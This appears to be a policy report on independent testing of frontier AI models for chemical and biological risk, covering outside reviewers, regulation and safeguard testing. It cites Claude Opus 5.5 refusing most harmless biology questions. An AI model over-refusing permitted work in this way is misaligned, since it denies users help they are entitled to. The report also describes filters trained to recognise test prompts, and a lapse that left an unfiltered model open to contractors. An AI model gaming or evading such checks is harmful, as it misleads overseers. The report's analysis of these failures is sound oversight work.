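Anthropic gave outsiders a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to examine for some risks, such as the model acting on its own. It disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities. The outside reviewers who judged the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 was probably below CB-2, but called this omission highly concerning. Frontier Design Group had run an exercise for Anthropic, and Dyno Therapeutics had supplied tasks, but Anthropic interpreted the results itself.

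The reviewers asked for at least one outsider to see all the unpublished data behind the decision and get answers to follow-up questions. SecureBio had already done something similar for one of Anthropic's risk reports, which cover several models at once. A review like this is much cheaper than a new trial. It can show that the existing measurements are too weak, though it produces no new ones. For Mythos 5.1, the judgement relied heavily on ratings from a few experts who sometimes disagreed, so a second opinion would have been useful.

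METR's reviews of Anthropic's work on automated AI research show what outsiders can achieve. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review and expected Anthropic to change the public report to match. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models had been low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would not have learned that informed outsiders disagreed about this.

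The public can check little of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which important findings relied on redacted material. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

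### Access, money and independence

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators would see that information and publish reasoned conclusions. An evaluator with this access could learn that the company had considered a test and decided not to run it, which a system card would not normally reveal.

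More access also makes evaluators a more attractive target for attackers. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that has access to a model without safeguards, or a list of ways past a company's filters, would need security close to the developer's own.

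Evaluators also need funding that doesn't depend on pleasing the companies they assess. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and accepts no money from others. It discloses which companies pay, and refuses any payment that depends on the results. Companies can ask it to remove confidential business information from a report, but they can't have unfavourable findings removed. SecureBio has also advised Anthropic on safeguards and helped build some of the company's tests. Few people have the expertise to do this work, so the same organisation may review a decision based on tests it helped create.

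Funding is growing quickly. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. In September, Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. Anthropic's share alone would average $200 million a year, enough to pay for about 100 laboratory trials the size of Active Site's. If few new trials follow, lack of money is unlikely to be the reason.

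It is less clear how independent this work will be. Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in whether customers trust the technology. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report it, and no settled system for paying them.

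### What the rules require

The clearest duty to test comes from the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to evaluate their most advanced models for each serious risk they identify, using methods that are at least state of the art. They must try to bring out as much of a model's ability as a realistic attacker could. Treating a model as high-risk as a precaution doesn't exempt a company from these requirements. Signatories must also test whether their safeguards work, including against jailbreaks and other attacks.

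The Code also requires independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A company can go without them if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none, or if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the company has already assessed and found acceptable. The second exception applies only if the new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks, apart from trivial differences, and the company has no reason to expect new dangers or any other material increase in risk.

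That exception could cover many small models that developers treat as high-risk by default. The reference model's risk only has to be acceptable after safeguards, so the company could presume that the reference model is itself dangerous. If a developer has judged its flagship acceptable because of its filters, and a small model has the same filters and scores no higher, the developer may be able to skip the outside evaluation that could have shown whether the small model needed the filters. Skipping it is reasonable if the only question is whether the public is safe enough, but it doesn't help distinguish the models. If the quick benchmarks are saturated, two quite different models could look the same.

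California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves much more to the developer. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how they apply safeguards and how they use outside assessors. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't prescribe particular tests, so a developer could apparently comply by writing a framework under which it presumes that new models are dangerous, and then following it.

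SB 53 may do more about safeguards that don't work as advertised. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A company that wrongly said its filters were running might therefore avoid a penalty if it believed they were, but would find that harder if it knew they were off.

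New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, after amendments, largely follows the Californian law, so a similar conclusion applies. The bill that New York's legislature first passed would have gone further by requiring developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out that new legislation increasingly relies on companies' safety frameworks to hold them to account. They assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria to find out what each commits its company to do. A law that enforces these frameworks will produce little testing if they don't commit companies to much of it.

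The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so companies may choose their auditors a month before they know the standards. Neither deadline settles whether companies must test the capabilities of a model they have already designated as high-risk. The standards could settle this by requiring a company to state what evidence supports each designation and when it last tried to improve that evidence.

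### Anthropic's own rules on outside review

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July requires a risk report every three to six months. In it, Anthropic must describe each covered model's capability evaluations, its safeguards and how well those safeguards work. Anthropic also promises "significant effort" to investigate the case that its models are dangerous. But it chooses the tests and may analyse similar models together, so a small model presumed to be CB-1 doesn't need its own trial.

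The policy requires full outside review only when a report covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the company has redacted so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge the report's conclusions. Reaching CB-1 or CB-2 doesn't trigger a review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can request a review of any report. The Next Web wrote in August that the Trust had not yet done so.

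When a full review takes place, the terms are fairly demanding. The Trust approves the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They receive the report with only the redactions that the law requires or that Anthropic needs to protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including any disagreement with its claims or redactions. But Anthropic sends the report to its board and the reviewers at about the same time, so the review can finish after the company has made its decision.

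A reviewer could also track changes to the thresholds. In May 2026, Anthropic narrowed CB-2 from models that could "significantly help" people develop new weapons to models that could replace scarce experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic accepted in its August report that its models might significantly help relevant attackers, but judged them to be below the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the narrower definition, but if a company can change its own thresholds, outsiders need to know whether a model fell below one because of new evidence or only because the definition changed.

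The table compares these rules. The entries for the White House accord reflect only the announced deadlines.

| Rule | Must the developer test the capabilities of a model it has designated? | Outside evaluators | Tests of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Required, unless the model is similar to an accepted one or no qualified evaluator is available | Required, including under attack |
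| California's SB 53 | Only as far as its own framework provides | Must disclose how far it used them | Only as far as its own framework provides |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| White House accord | Not settled | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Depends on the standards due by 31 January 2027 |
| Anthropic's policy | Yes, but it chooses the tests and can group models | Compulsory only for heavily redacted reports on models that can automate AI research | Must report how effective they are |

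### Standards for reporting biology tests

Better reporting is probably the cheapest remedy. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, drawn up in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. A developer would state which results, if any, would rule a dangerous capability in or out. It would also describe the model version tested, the active safeguards, the human scores used for comparison and the uncertainty in the results. It would explain what could prove its conclusion wrong and say how long its staff had to interpret the results before release.

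This would help by making the shortage of informative tests visible. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI would have had to state which biology scores would have changed the designation, or admit that none would have.

Some details are too dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give these to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that body in their reports. Anthropic could do this with the biology thresholds it now withholds. The public would then know that someone outside the company had seen them.

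McCaslin and colleagues state that their standard measures how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. A company could therefore complete the whole checklist for a saturated quiz, and careful reporting might even give a weak test more credibility than it deserves. The standard would work best alongside a reviewer who can object to the choice of test.

### Deadlines for provisional designations

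A regulator, or a developer's own policy, could set a date by which the developer must try to resolve a provisional designation. The safeguards would stay in place after that date, but the developer would have to present new evidence that the model is above or below the threshold, show an outside reviewer why no practical test could settle the matter, or pay a charge. Anthropic has left open since May 2025 whether Opus 4 is above the threshold, and nothing in its policy has forced it to revisit the question.

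A charge for missing the deadline makes a test worth more to the developer. In the earlier invented example, testing a short-lived model was worth $1.2m to the developer and cost $2m. A $1m charge would raise the test's value to $2.2m, so the developer should run it. For a developer whose filters already run for other models, the test was worth nothing, so the charge would have to exceed $2m.

The developer might run a test just for show. If rerunning an old quiz for $100,000 also satisfied the rule, it would do that instead. Anthropic's experience suggests that short deadlines can push even sincere testers in this direction. In 2024, it lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had made its teams favour frequent evaluations over thorough testing and better methods. A deadline should therefore require a test that an outsider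 agrees could change the answer, and allow enough time to build it.

A model may be replaced before a biology trial can be finished. Google released four generations of Flash in under four months, so a six-month deadline for each one would expire after its successor had arrived. Attaching the deadline to a level of ability would make more sense. Anthropic, for instance, might have a year to find out whether models that score about as well as Haiku 5.5 reach CB-1. The answer would also apply to later models at that level, at least until someone found a better way to draw out their abilities.

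A deadline could also push a company to clear a model too soon, which could remove safeguards that a dangerous model needs. Wrongly declaring a model dangerous only wastes some effort on safeguards, so the rule should require stronger evidence for a clearance than for a finding of danger. It should also let a company report that its test was inconclusive.

### Lighter safeguards in return for evidence

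A regulator could also reward good evidence by requiring strong safeguards by default and allowing lighter ones for a model that passes an agreed test. Like the tenfold margin for pesticides, this would give developers a reason to test, but a weak one where the safeguards cost them little. Developers might respond more to other rewards, such as permission to publish a model's weights, fewer reporting duties or a faster government review.

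A larger reward gives a company more reason to look for a test that its model will pass. The test in the earlier example clears 5% of dangerous models. If a company could run four independent tests of the same quality and submit only the best result, about 19% of dangerous models would be cleared. The expected saving would rise from $8.5m to about $11.8m, but the expected loss would rise from $5m to about $18.5m. A company wouldn't do this if it had to cover the loss itself, but it might if it expected the public to bear most of it.

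Regulators can limit this by having an outside evaluator choose the test and register the pass mark before anyone sees a result. The developer should have to report every attempt, and the evaluator's fee and future work shouldn't depend on the outcome. An evaluator that gets most of its income from a few developers may still worry about losing their business, which is a good reason for someone other than the developer to appoint it.

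### Shared funding

Sharing the cost of a test would keep one developer from paying for all of it while others also benefit. If the developer, the two rivals and the government in the earlier example split the $2m cost equally, each would pay $0.5m, less than the test is worth to it. But a rival that refused to join would get the same information without paying. Charging every large developer a compulsory fee, or using public money, would avoid this.

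The laboratory trial that the Frontier Model Forum helped fund shows that competitors can cooperate on an expensive study without controlling its design. It doesn't show that they would do so every six months or agree to test each company's models separately. Companies might readily pay for research on AI in general but resist a study that could show their own model is the most dangerous. If they controlled the funding, they might choose easy or vague questions. An independent board could set the questions instead, and companies could advise only on safety and on how to get the best performance from their models.

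A common fund can also narrow the range of tests. Developers may cut their own testing if they assume the fund will find any problem, and they would then all miss the same problems. The new tests in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card show the value of some variety. Turner notes that an outside company, Sequitur Research, ran one of them, a simulation of laboratory work in which the model had to alter the DNA of three harmless organisms and plan how to check the results.

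### Required tests of safeguards

None of these incentives for capability tests would show whether the safeguards work. To find out, a regulator could require outsiders to attack each designated model before release and regularly afterwards, and to publish what they find. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7 suggest this would reveal real differences. It would also be affordable, since BioTIER needs no laboratory or human participants and SecureBio already repeats it on models from ten developers.

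Developers could train their filters to recognise the test prompts. SecureBio tries to prevent this by keeping some tasks private, checking whether others have leaked and forbidding companies to train on them. A developer could also get a perfect refusal score by blocking all biology, so the test has to include harmless questions too. In late October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of hazardous prompts but answered only 37.3% of the harmless and borderline ones. A week later it answered 56.7% of the harmless and borderline prompts and still refused almost all the hazardous ones, which suggests that much of the earlier blocking was unnecessary.

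A fixed set of prompts is a poor test of how a model withstands attackers who keep inventing new tricks, so required tests should also give skilled people enough time to look for jailbreaks, as bounty programmes and the UK's institute do. To judge how much a successful jailbreak matters, the testers would also need a current measure of what the model can do without its safeguards. A developer that had stopped measuring capability would have to resume or let the testers do it.

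Testing the public product also can't reveal what happens elsewhere in a company. Anthropic left filters off for contractors only on the platforms the contractors used. In a separate lapse, a few contractors obtained a key that gave them access to several models. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biological filters blocking its answers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip. An evaluator with an employee's access could list every route to a model and check that the filters were running on each.
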